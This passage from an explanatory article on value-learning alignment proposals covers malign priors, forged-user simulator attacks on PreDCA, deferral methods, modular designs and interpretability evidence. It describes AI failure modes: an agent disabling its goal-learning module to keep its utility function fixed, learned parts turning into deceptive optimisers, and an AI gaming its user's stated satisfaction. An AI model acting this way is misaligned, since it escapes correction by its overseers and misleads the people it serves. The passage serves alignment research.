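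The participants disagree about how much this matters. Wyeth argues that the other universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early, have plenty of computing power, and contain beings who care a great deal about other universes and can coordinate with rivals who do the same. He also argues that moments special enough for a short program to single out become rarer over time, so an AI that passes many of them without interference should gradually stop expecting it. He guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. Christiano himself thinks the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, because it arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents it reasons about, and designers have other reasons to avoid that. Kosoy thinks the threat is robust. She argues that any powerful AI has to prefer simple explanations, and that if its hypotheses are about its own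 observations, the threat arises once the AI is clever enough to reason about which civilisations would simulate it.

### Two hypotheses and one set of observations

If an AI looks for its user inside its hypotheses, the simulators can predict every observation correctly and deceive it only about who the user is. Most of this debate assumes instead that they have to make a false prediction at some point, which exposes them to refutation.

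Suppose Maria sits at the terminal of an AI called G. Under hypothesis M, the universe is as it seems and Maria is the user. Under hypothesis F, a simulator runs Maria's whole universe on a computer in another universe. The simulator could have stopped the simulation before anyone built G, so it is a precursor. It also reads G's outputs as soon as they appear and could respond by changing a few atoms near G's sensors, long before Maria can press a key. It never changes anything, but PreDCA's test depends on what the simulator could do, so under the rule that selects the nearest precursor, the simulator is the user. It is a forged human, an agent that passes the test the AI uses to recognise the human it should serve.

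Both hypotheses give every possible history the same probability, P(h | M) = P(h | F), so by Bayes' theorem

P(M | h) / P(F | h) = P(M) / P(F)

however long h becomes. G can't settle the matter by asking, either. If it displays "Are you my user?" and Maria types "Yes", both hypotheses predicted her reply. The only thing that can favour one over the other is the difference in their lengths.

Suppose G can build a clinic, build a large computer to run a program that the simulator wants, or build smaller versions of both. The last two columns give the average value of each plan when G weights the two utility functions by the probabilities of the hypotheses.

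| Plan | Maria's utility | Simulator's utility | Average if F is 1 bit shorter | Average if M is 3 bits shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Computer | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

If F is one bit shorter than M, it has two thirds of the probability. An agent that keeps only the most probable model, as Hibbard's λ(h) does, discards M and builds the computer. It will never reconsider, because no observation can restore M. An agent that keeps the mixture builds both, so Maria gets 0.6 instead of 0.1. If M is three bits shorter than F, both agents build the clinic.

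The mixture isn't always better for Maria. If M is only one bit shorter, the single-model agent serves her alone, while the mixture still builds both and uses resources on a simulator who probably doesn't exist. When F leads by 102 bits, as in the earlier count, the mixture builds the computer too. Keeping a mixture protects her only if the true hypothesis is close to the lead and the AI averages utilities. If the AI takes a vote among the hypotheses instead, the mixture acts exactly like the single model.

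Hibbard's list of names and channels doesn't remove this risk. A malign program could reproduce everything Maria has typed and still return the simulator's ratings when the second-stage agent shows the modelled Maria an imagined future. The real Maria will never see most of those futures, so she won't give answers that contradict their ratings.

### Discarding hypotheses with the wrong precursors

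In PreDCA's original defence, the AI lists its own precursors under each hypothesis and discards the hypothesis if any of them is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. The precursor test should detect anyone who runs the AI's whole universe, because they could have prevented the AI from existing.

Kosoy states three requirements for the classifier that does the checking. It must recognise humans as benign. It must treat the non-human agents in our real past, such as dogs and earlier AI systems, as irrelevant. For most malign hypotheses, weighted by probability, it must flag at least one precursor as malign. The classifier could use the agency score g, how much computation each precursor appears to use, a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience, and what people know about other AIs.

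A single false alarm would be disastrous, because G would discard the true hypothesis. If all of the roughly 100 billion humans who ever lived are precursors, a classifier that wrongly flagged one person in ten billion would flag about ten of them. The word "definitely" in the rule is meant to prevent this, but the more doubt the classifier allows, the easier it is for a simulator to pass.

Catching most malign hypotheses may also not be enough. If they start with 2^102 times the weight of the true hypothesis and the classifier misses a millionth of that weight, those that remain still have about 2^82 times the weight of the true hypothesis. If they start with the same weight as the true hypothesis, missing 1 per cent leaves them with about 1 per cent of the total, which a mixture could tolerate. The filter therefore depends on first removing the malign hypotheses' advantage in weight.

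Infra-Bayesian physicalism is supposed to do that, because its hypotheses need no extra rules to connect the laws of physics to the AI's camera. In the earlier table, leaving out the bits needed to locate the camera reduces the direct hypothesis to 400 bits and the detour to 538. In the discussion of Xu's essay, Kosoy said that malign hypotheses would remain but would lose their astronomical advantage. Christiano agreed that this removes one of their advantages but doubted that it would be enough. Kosoy asked him what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one doesn't. She also imagined an exception. If the exact value of a physical constant turned out to be one that simulators like to use, that would be real evidence for a simulation, and an AI would be wrong to ignore it.

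Kosoy lists the classifier among her main concerns about PreDCA. When she proposed the protocol, she had no concrete plan for building the classifier, because doing so needs knowledge from outside computer science. Soto doubts that a model of human thinking would help much. The model would have to be extremely precise, because simulators can make themselves resemble humans as closely as the AI's search through hypotheses allows. It also could describe only how humans compute, not what they are made of. He concludes that PreDCA may still amount to pruning a vast search with approximate rules, as many other proposals do, and that this could remain its main source of danger.

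### Whether the user and the AI would agree

Kosoy later suggested that PreDCA might not need the filter. Her reason is a conjecture modelled on a 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. He proved that two people who start with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge between them, even if they have seen different evidence.

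Agents whose hypotheses are about their own observations don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because each has a prior centred on itself. Kosoy illustrates the problem with a story about a powerful being whom wizards summon to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid from a nearby village. A simulation would explain this, since simulators would want to influence a being with so much power. A milkmaid who saw the same events would have much less reason to believe she was in a simulation, because nobody would bother to simulate a world just to deceive her. An AI and its user could likewise disagree about whether they are in a simulation.

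In infra-Bayesian physicalism, neither agent's viewpoint is special. Kosoy conjectures that two agents will converge to compatible beliefs if

- they share the same physical universe
- each can see what the other sees
- neither has a privileged place in the universe
- they start with similar or compatible priors
- possibly, they have similar utility functions.

A simulation detailed enough to fool G indefinitely must contain a detailed Maria, because G watches her, and she should find the hypothesis as plausible as G does. Kosoy argues that if the conjecture is true, G will converge to hypotheses that all contain Maria and whose causal links confirm her as the user. G may reach conclusions that she hasn't, but only because it reasons better.

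The last condition could make the result useless, because G is supposed to learn Maria's utility function and the theorem would assume that they already share one. Kosoy doesn't know whether the condition is needed. If it is, she hopes the circularity will turn out to be harmless, as it does in some results about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code.

The conjecture also requires Maria to reason at least approximately as an infra-Bayesian physicalist, and real people may not. Kosoy has said that she has neither a proof nor a precise statement of the theorem. Even a proof that G and Maria agree about how likely a simulation is would not be enough, because they could both give F the same probability and, under F, the simulator would still be nearer to G than Maria is. Much therefore depends on how the AI decides who its user is.

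### Soto's faster simulator

Soto raised this problem with Kosoy in 2022. He imagined a simulator that makes microscopic changes to what the AI perceives, in response to what the AI does, and that sees the AI's outputs before the simulated user can, perhaps by slowing the simulation down. The simulator would then have a tighter causal loop with the AI than any human in the simulation, and the AI would mistake it for the user.

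Kosoy answered that under her threshold rule, which counts everyone with a tight enough loop as a user, the AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly one user. Hypothesis F fails this test because both Maria and the simulator fall within the threshold. But the rule also means that two people couldn't share the terminal after all. G would discard the true hypothesis if a colleague were looking over Maria's shoulder and could respond as quickly as she does.

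Soto then asked whether simulators could bring themselves inside the threshold and push the human out. Kosoy said no, because the simulation has to match the real world in everything the AI can see, or the AI's observations will refute it. The simulation must therefore compute the AI and the user responding to each other, and it can't make their interaction any looser than it really is.

He objected that this holds only where the AI is already certain of every detail. A simulator could alter parts of Maria's brain that G knows little about, so that information takes longer to travel between them. Kosoy replied that a slight delay would still leave the user within the threshold. Suppose Maria normally responds within 5 seconds and the threshold is 10. A 50-millisecond delay might go unnoticed, but she would still respond within 5.05 seconds. To push her past 10 seconds, the simulator would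 have to delay her replies by about 5 seconds, and G would see that the real Maria answers sooner. Soto accepted this.

The margin works only if the designers set the threshold well. At 5.01 seconds, the same delay would be enough to exclude her.

Kosoy was more worried about a simulation that uses less computation by modeling Maria only coarsely, well enough to predict what G observes of her but without running anything that counts as an agent. The simulator would then be the only user, and the hypothesis would pass. She suggested that designers might have to define coarse agents and count them as possible users. She also thought it might turn out that anything that predicts a person well enough has to be an agent with similar goals, in which case there would be no problem to solve. She expects that no one can tell until more of the mathematics is worked out.

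Soto's broader doubt was that there are too many possible attacks for any human-made procedure to exclude them all. Kosoy pointed to cryptography, where protocols resist every attack in a vast space as long as certain assumptions hold. The comparison shows that the variety of attacks alone doesn't make defence impossible. But cryptographers define precisely what an attacker can do and base their proofs on well-studied assumptions, while Kosoy says her own arguments are informal and that she hopes to turn them into a theorem.

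### Deferring when hypotheses disagree

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed a different kind of protection in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Their system learns to imitate a human demonstrator and asks for help when its leading models of the demonstrator disagree. It ranks the models by probability and keeps those that aren't too improbable compared with the ones above them. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

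Suppose one model predicts that Maria will choose tea with probability 0.9 and coffee with 0.1, while another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The system chooses tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with 0.1, and asks her with the remaining 0.3. A malign model can't make the system take any action to which the true model assigns a low probability, as long as the system still keeps the true model. Each answer also lowers the weight of the models that predicted it badly, so the system asks less and less often.

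M and F differ on whether Maria is the user, but an imitator works without resolving this. Both make the same predictions about what she will type, so the system copies her equally well under either. However, it can't do much that she wouldn't do herself.

A planner that serves its user does need to know. It could borrow the method by asking whenever its leading hypotheses imply different plans. The best plan is the clinic under M and the computer under F, so G asks, and Maria types "the clinic". Both hypotheses predicted that answer, so neither loses weight, and G will have to ask again at the next decision where they differ. The method therefore lets G notice the disagreement about identity before acting, but the answers never resolve it. G could obey whatever is typed at the keyboard, which would protect Maria from the simulator, but it would then be relying on her judgement of each plan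 and would get little benefit from having inferred her utility function.

To notice the disagreement, G must also still have M among its hypotheses. In the discussion of Xu's essay, a reader suggested that an AI should pause whenever its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that an AI that pauses for every tiny conflict will always be pausing, and if it ignores conflicts below some margin, the malign hypotheses win because they are astronomically more probable. Christiano roughly estimated that such methods stop working once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability, so the true hypothesis can be at most about 30 bits longer than its rivals. With a gap of 102 bits, G would drop M and build the computer without asking. Kosoy expects thresholds to become much more useful once physicalism has removed the malign hypotheses' lead.

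## Building the design with neural networks

No computer could run Hibbard's search through programs, and nobody knows how much computation the bridge transform would need. *Finding Goals in the World Model* attempts to carry out the same plan with neural networks. Jeremy Gillen and two co-authors, who sign as Thomas and James, wrote it in 2022 during a training programme for alignment researchers. John Wentworth mentored them.

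The design assumes that the first AI with broadly human-level abilities will come fairly soon and will resemble EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each by searching ahead in a learned model of the game. The new system would have a much larger model and a more capable search. Most importantly, programmers would write the search themselves and give it a utility function to maximise, instead of training one large network that might pick up goals of its own.

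The system serves one person, the operator. The authors think extending it to many people would not be too hard, but that seems optimistic given the trouble Hibbard had with combining ratings.

### From prediction to action

The design has four parts:

1. A generative world model learns to predict observations, and its designers judge it on nothing else. It summarises the world at each moment in a latent state, a set of numbers that it updates as observations come in.
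2. An "Agentometer" looks for agents in the world model while it trains, and an operator recogniser picks out the operator. Together they give a probability to each policy that the operator might be following.
3. A "Utiliscope" turns those probabilities into probabilities for the operator's utility function.
4. An action selector tries out sequences of actions in the world model and chooses those whose predicted results have the highest utility. The designers attach it only when the Utiliscope's output is good enough.

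The Utiliscope uses the rule that weighs a goal's simplicity against the operator's competence at it. The policy is uncertain too, so the rule becomes

P(U) ∝ 2^-K(U) × Σ_π P(π) 2^g(π|U),

where P(π) is the probability that the operator follows policy π. Each utility function takes a sequence of latent states as its input, much as Hibbard's model-based functions do. The authors don't know how long the sequence should be. One that covers the whole future of the universe would be hard to implement, while one that covers a few seconds couldn't show whether somebody kept a promise. They also give no test for when the output is good enough to start acting.

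Their toy implementation uses short lists of possibilities. It also keeps the agent separate from its environment, so the program receives the policy directly and doesn't have to find it inside a model. It therefore tests the third part of the design but not the second.

The Utiliscope's output keeps changing after the action selector starts work. A reader of the proposal pointed out that the AI could therefore make the same mistake as Armstrong's cake-baking agent. If the AI thinks people probably want to spend their lives in a blissful coma, and judges every possible answer by that current belief, it will impose the coma without asking. It may also disable the Utiliscope to keep its utility function from changing.

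### Objections and replies

Gillen and co-authors list several objections themselves. One is that an end-to-end system would probably reach general intelligence first, because training the parts separately uses computing power less efficiently than training everything together. They find this plausible, but reply that a modular system should need less data because its structure already contains useful assumptions. They also think researchers were neglecting the possibility that modular systems would outcompete end-to-end ones.

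Another objection is that the Agentometer might find malign agents, or it might find chess programs, evolution or thermometers that have simpler goals than people and pursue them more competently. The formula above can make even a small recognition error decisive. Suppose the recogniser assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to the operator being Maria and 0.1 per cent to it being a chess program on her phone. If g − K(U) is 25 bits for Maria's best-fitting goal and 60 bits for the chess program's, the weights are 0.999 × 2^25 and 0.001 × 2^60. The Utiliscope then gives winning at chess about 34 million times the weight of Maria's goal. Working out the goal probabilities separately for each candidate and then averaging them would keep the chess program's weight at 0.1 per cent. According to the proposal, the recogniser might have to be very robust, though PreDCA's precursor test would leave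 it less to do.

A third worry is that nobody can write a good enough search by hand, so powerful search would have to be learned, and the learned part may have goals of its own. One reply is that a simple search could find actions that carry out a more sophisticated one, such as writing down a plan and repeatedly editing it. Language models do something similar when they reason step by step in text. Learned search does occur, at least on a small scale. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, without a built-in planner. It used linear probes, simple formulas that read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations, to recover the network's plans for where the player would step and which way it would push each box.

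The hand-written search also relies on learned shortcuts, which designers train to predict what the full search would choose. These shortcuts might become optimisers with different goals. The Agentometer may need shortcuts as well, and it simulates many agents that might try to gain influence.

The world model poses the largest risk of this kind. Because it has to model agents, it could probably predict well during training in pursuit of some other aim. Limiting the computing power of the shortcuts might keep them harmless, but a world model with the same limits couldn't do its job. The authors think it more likely that the world model will aim only at prediction but contain simulated malign agents. A robust operator recogniser would then be enough, provided those agents don't influence how the world model represents itself. They also suggest using the Agentometer to check that self-representation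 for unwanted agents, but they had not worked this out.

All three changed their minds somewhat while working on the proposal. Gillen had not thought unintended goals inside the learned parts were a core problem, but came to see them as the main one. He still thought training on prediction was less likely to produce a deceptive system than reinforcement learning in game-like environments, or would take longer to do so, though he warned this might be "dodgy intuition". Thomas agreed with him about the danger. He also came to doubt that systems like EfficientZero would lead to general intelligence. He instead expected a powerful learned search inside an end-to-end system, which the design doesn't cover. James still hoped modules would make alignment easier, but less than he had thought. He wanted more experiments on whether the formal definitions carry over to neural networks, and had become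 more worried about choosing the right priors.

### Finding a policy and replacing it

Gillen identified the key difficulty as finding agents, or even just computations, in the world model and replacing them with others. The bridge transform solves this in theory, but it doesn't apply to a trained network.

The score g compares the operator's success with that of random policies, so the AI has to replace the operator's choices in its world model. To score Maria as a shopper, it has to run the model with a random policy's choices in place of hers, and repeat this for many other policies. If her g is 45 bits, only about one random policy in 35 trillion does as well as she does, so simple sampling is impractical. The action selector's search might speed up the calculation.

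First, the AI needs a list of candidates. One author, replying to a reader, suggested searching through parts of the network, or through pairs of regions in its activation space. Neither is practical as it stands. A network with only 1,000 units has about 10^301 possible subsets. The author hoped that researchers could find shortcuts once they knew what kind of object to look for.

The reader had asked why the formula was necessary if researchers could find agents inside a network and watch which set of preferences became active when the AI looked at the operator. The author replied that g should still work if a very advanced AI represented people in a way nobody recognised, because g measures how well a computation achieves goals, regardless of how it is built. The candidates could then be a rough collection that included many things other than agents. But someone must still be able to run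 each candidate and replace it, which already requires a detailed understanding of the network.

The network may also lack the information that the replacement needs. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a model can predict: how an environment responds to any actions, how an agent responds to any observations, and what the two actually do together. A network that learns from recordings of Maria's life is trained only on the third.

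Their example is an environment with one hidden bit. The action "reset" sets the bit by tossing a coin, "hold" leaves it alone, and each step gives an unreliable reading of it. Repeated holds give more and more evidence about the bit, so a model that can handle any number of holds needs infinitely many states. If a controller chooses the actions and never holds more than twice in a row, a model of the controller and the environment together needs only five states. This model predicts everything that happens under that controller, but it can't predict what a third hold would reveal.

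Baltieri and colleagues' formal model outputs a failure symbol in such cases. A neural network would usually output an ordinary-looking prediction, whether or not it had learned anything relevant. Replacing Maria's policy with a random one would lead to such cases almost immediately, because a random policy would do things that she and everyone else in the recordings never do.

### Networks that predict interacting agents

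Experiments on small networks offer the clearest evidence that a predictor can track several agents separately. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) built pairs of artificial agents that exchange symbols. Each agent has a hidden state, and fixed probabilities determine how it reacts to a symbol from the other. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, learned to predict the exchange.

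An ideal observer can't see an agent's hidden state but can calculate how probable each state is. Linear probes recovered those probabilities for both agents from the transformer's last layer, with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. The information about each agent occupied its own subspace, a separate set of directions in the space of activations. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations about one agent with what it would have been after a different exchange, the network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those an ideal observer would make after that change.

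Keeping a separate record of each agent takes far fewer dimensions than keeping a joint record of them all. In one set-up, where agents passed messages around as in the game of telephone, separate records needed 8 dimensions per agent, while a joint record of N agents needed 9^N − 1. For five agents, that is 40 dimensions against 59,048. With three to five agents, the networks used almost exactly as many dimensions as separate records would.

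These results are encouraging for the 2022 design, but it needs a different kind of edit. Calculating g requires replacing an agent's rules, whereas these edits changed only the network's representation of the agent's state. Some of the artificial processes were also hard to edit.

The separation was weaker when the network received only part of the data. Hiding one agent's symbols raised the number of dimensions an ideal observer needs from 8 to about 22. The number that captured 95 per cent of the variation in the trained networks rose from 16 to 27 on average. A model of society would always have this problem, because its data would cover only a small part of what people do.

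Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any two streams of symbols can be described as the output of two agents reacting to each other. A neat division into two parts therefore doesn't prove that either part is an agent in Kosoy's sense. The same process may divide in several ways, and they don't know which division a transformer will learn. They could check their results only because they had built the agents themselves.

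### Beliefs and goals in language models

Language models learn from text about people, so their representations of people are closer to what the design needs. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, tested models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models could usually report both colours correctly. To find which part of the activations kept the two colours apart, the researchers copied small parts of the activations from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed.

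A subspace, called a slot, controls the colour in the model's answer. Copying the slot from a prompt about a red cup makes the model answer "red" instead of "blue" when asked what Anna thinks. But a slot found with questions about belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87 to 95 per cent of its usual effect, so Anna's belief has no slot of its own.

A different subspace, at the end of the question, determines whether the model reports the belief or the fact. When the researchers copied this "router" from a prompt about another object in another colour, the answer switched between the colour Anna believed the object to be and its true colour every time, and never became the other prompt's colour. Belief and reality have separate routers. In one model, removing the belief router cut correct answers about beliefs from 95.6 per cent to zero, and removing the reality router cut those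 about reality from 100 to 2.2 per cent.

This makes it harder to extract a network's representation of a person as a separate piece. Editing the slot to change what Anna believes would also change the colour that the model reports for the real cup. Probes can also mislead. In one model, a probe perfectly classified sentences as being about belief or reality from the activations at the colour word, yet the slot that controlled the answer did not separate the two. Steele and colleagues used short, similar sentences and asked only about colours and materials. They did not test whether the models could predict Anna's actions from her belief.

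Language models' representations of other people's beliefs also depend on wording. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes work by Bortoletto and colleagues in which these representations improved with model size but shifted when the prompt changed in ways that should not matter. Representations of what was actually true were more stable. An Agentometer would be of little use if it identified Maria differently each time the prompt was reworded.

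There is less evidence about goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a six-layer transformer to predict behaviour in a grid world without labels for the current subgoal. In results averaged over ten training runs, linear probes could later decode the subgoals from its deeper layers. Probes near the output became less accurate after 100,000 training steps, so more training does not always make subgoals easier to decode.

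In larger models, researchers have found directions in the activations that correspond to traits. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) trained a probe on layer 48 of Llama-3.3-70B to measure traits such as a simulated person's willingness to take risks. Adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations makes the simulated person more or less cautious. This changes one tendency, whereas the 2022 design must be able to replace the character's whole policy. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that models represent what the sender of a message intended more reliably than they act on it. If that also holds for values, reading a model's activations could reveal things about Maria that her simulated answers would not, which would be an advantage over Hibbard's method of asking.

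In nearly all these experiments, the researchers had to know the right answer in advance. To train a probe for subgoals, they needed examples labelled with the true subgoal. Nobody can supply such labels for what Maria ultimately wants, since that is what the Utiliscope is supposed to discover.

### World models inside capable agents

The design also needs a good world model to search. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned such a model, even if nobody trained it to predict anything.

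The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a coffee machine works 30 per cent of the time and we want to know whether the agent has learned this. We give the agent a goal it can satisfy either by ringing a bell and then getting coffee on at most k of its next 50 attempts, or by knocking on the counter and then getting coffee on more than k. Its first action shows which outcome it expects. An ideal agent knocks when k is 14 or less and rings when k is 15 or more, so we can estimate the probability as 15/50, or 30 per cent.

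Real agents make mistakes. Suppose that on every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If p is the true probability of some transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The 50 attempts make a goal of 101 steps, because each attempt counts as two steps and the bell or the knock adds one. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for this goal and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. An agent that plans further ahead must therefore have a more accurate model. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need one, and we may learn nothing about these probabilities from its choices.

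In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, and its average error fell as the agents handled longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The result partly answers the objection about efficiency, because an end-to-end system also has to learn a world model. Training the parts together might still be more efficient. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 attempts, the 101-step bound allows an error of almost 0.005, nearly five times the true probability, so the agent might not have learned that it can happen.

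None of this locates a human. The method needs a list of the environment's states before it starts, so someone who wanted to ask about Maria's preferences would already have to know which states represent them. It returns the probabilities of moving between states but doesn't indicate which states belong to a person or which changes are her actions. Because it works entirely from the agent's choices, it also doesn't show where in the network the world model is. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan.

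The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of the world, which nobody does when dealing with another person. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption and also allows the agent to act at random, as long as δ is below one half. The new theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states themselves and the agent has to know how those states behave to choose the right first action. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent can perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world. An AI that learned to make Maria say she was satisfied would be in that position, and the theorem would not assure us that it had learned what she wants.
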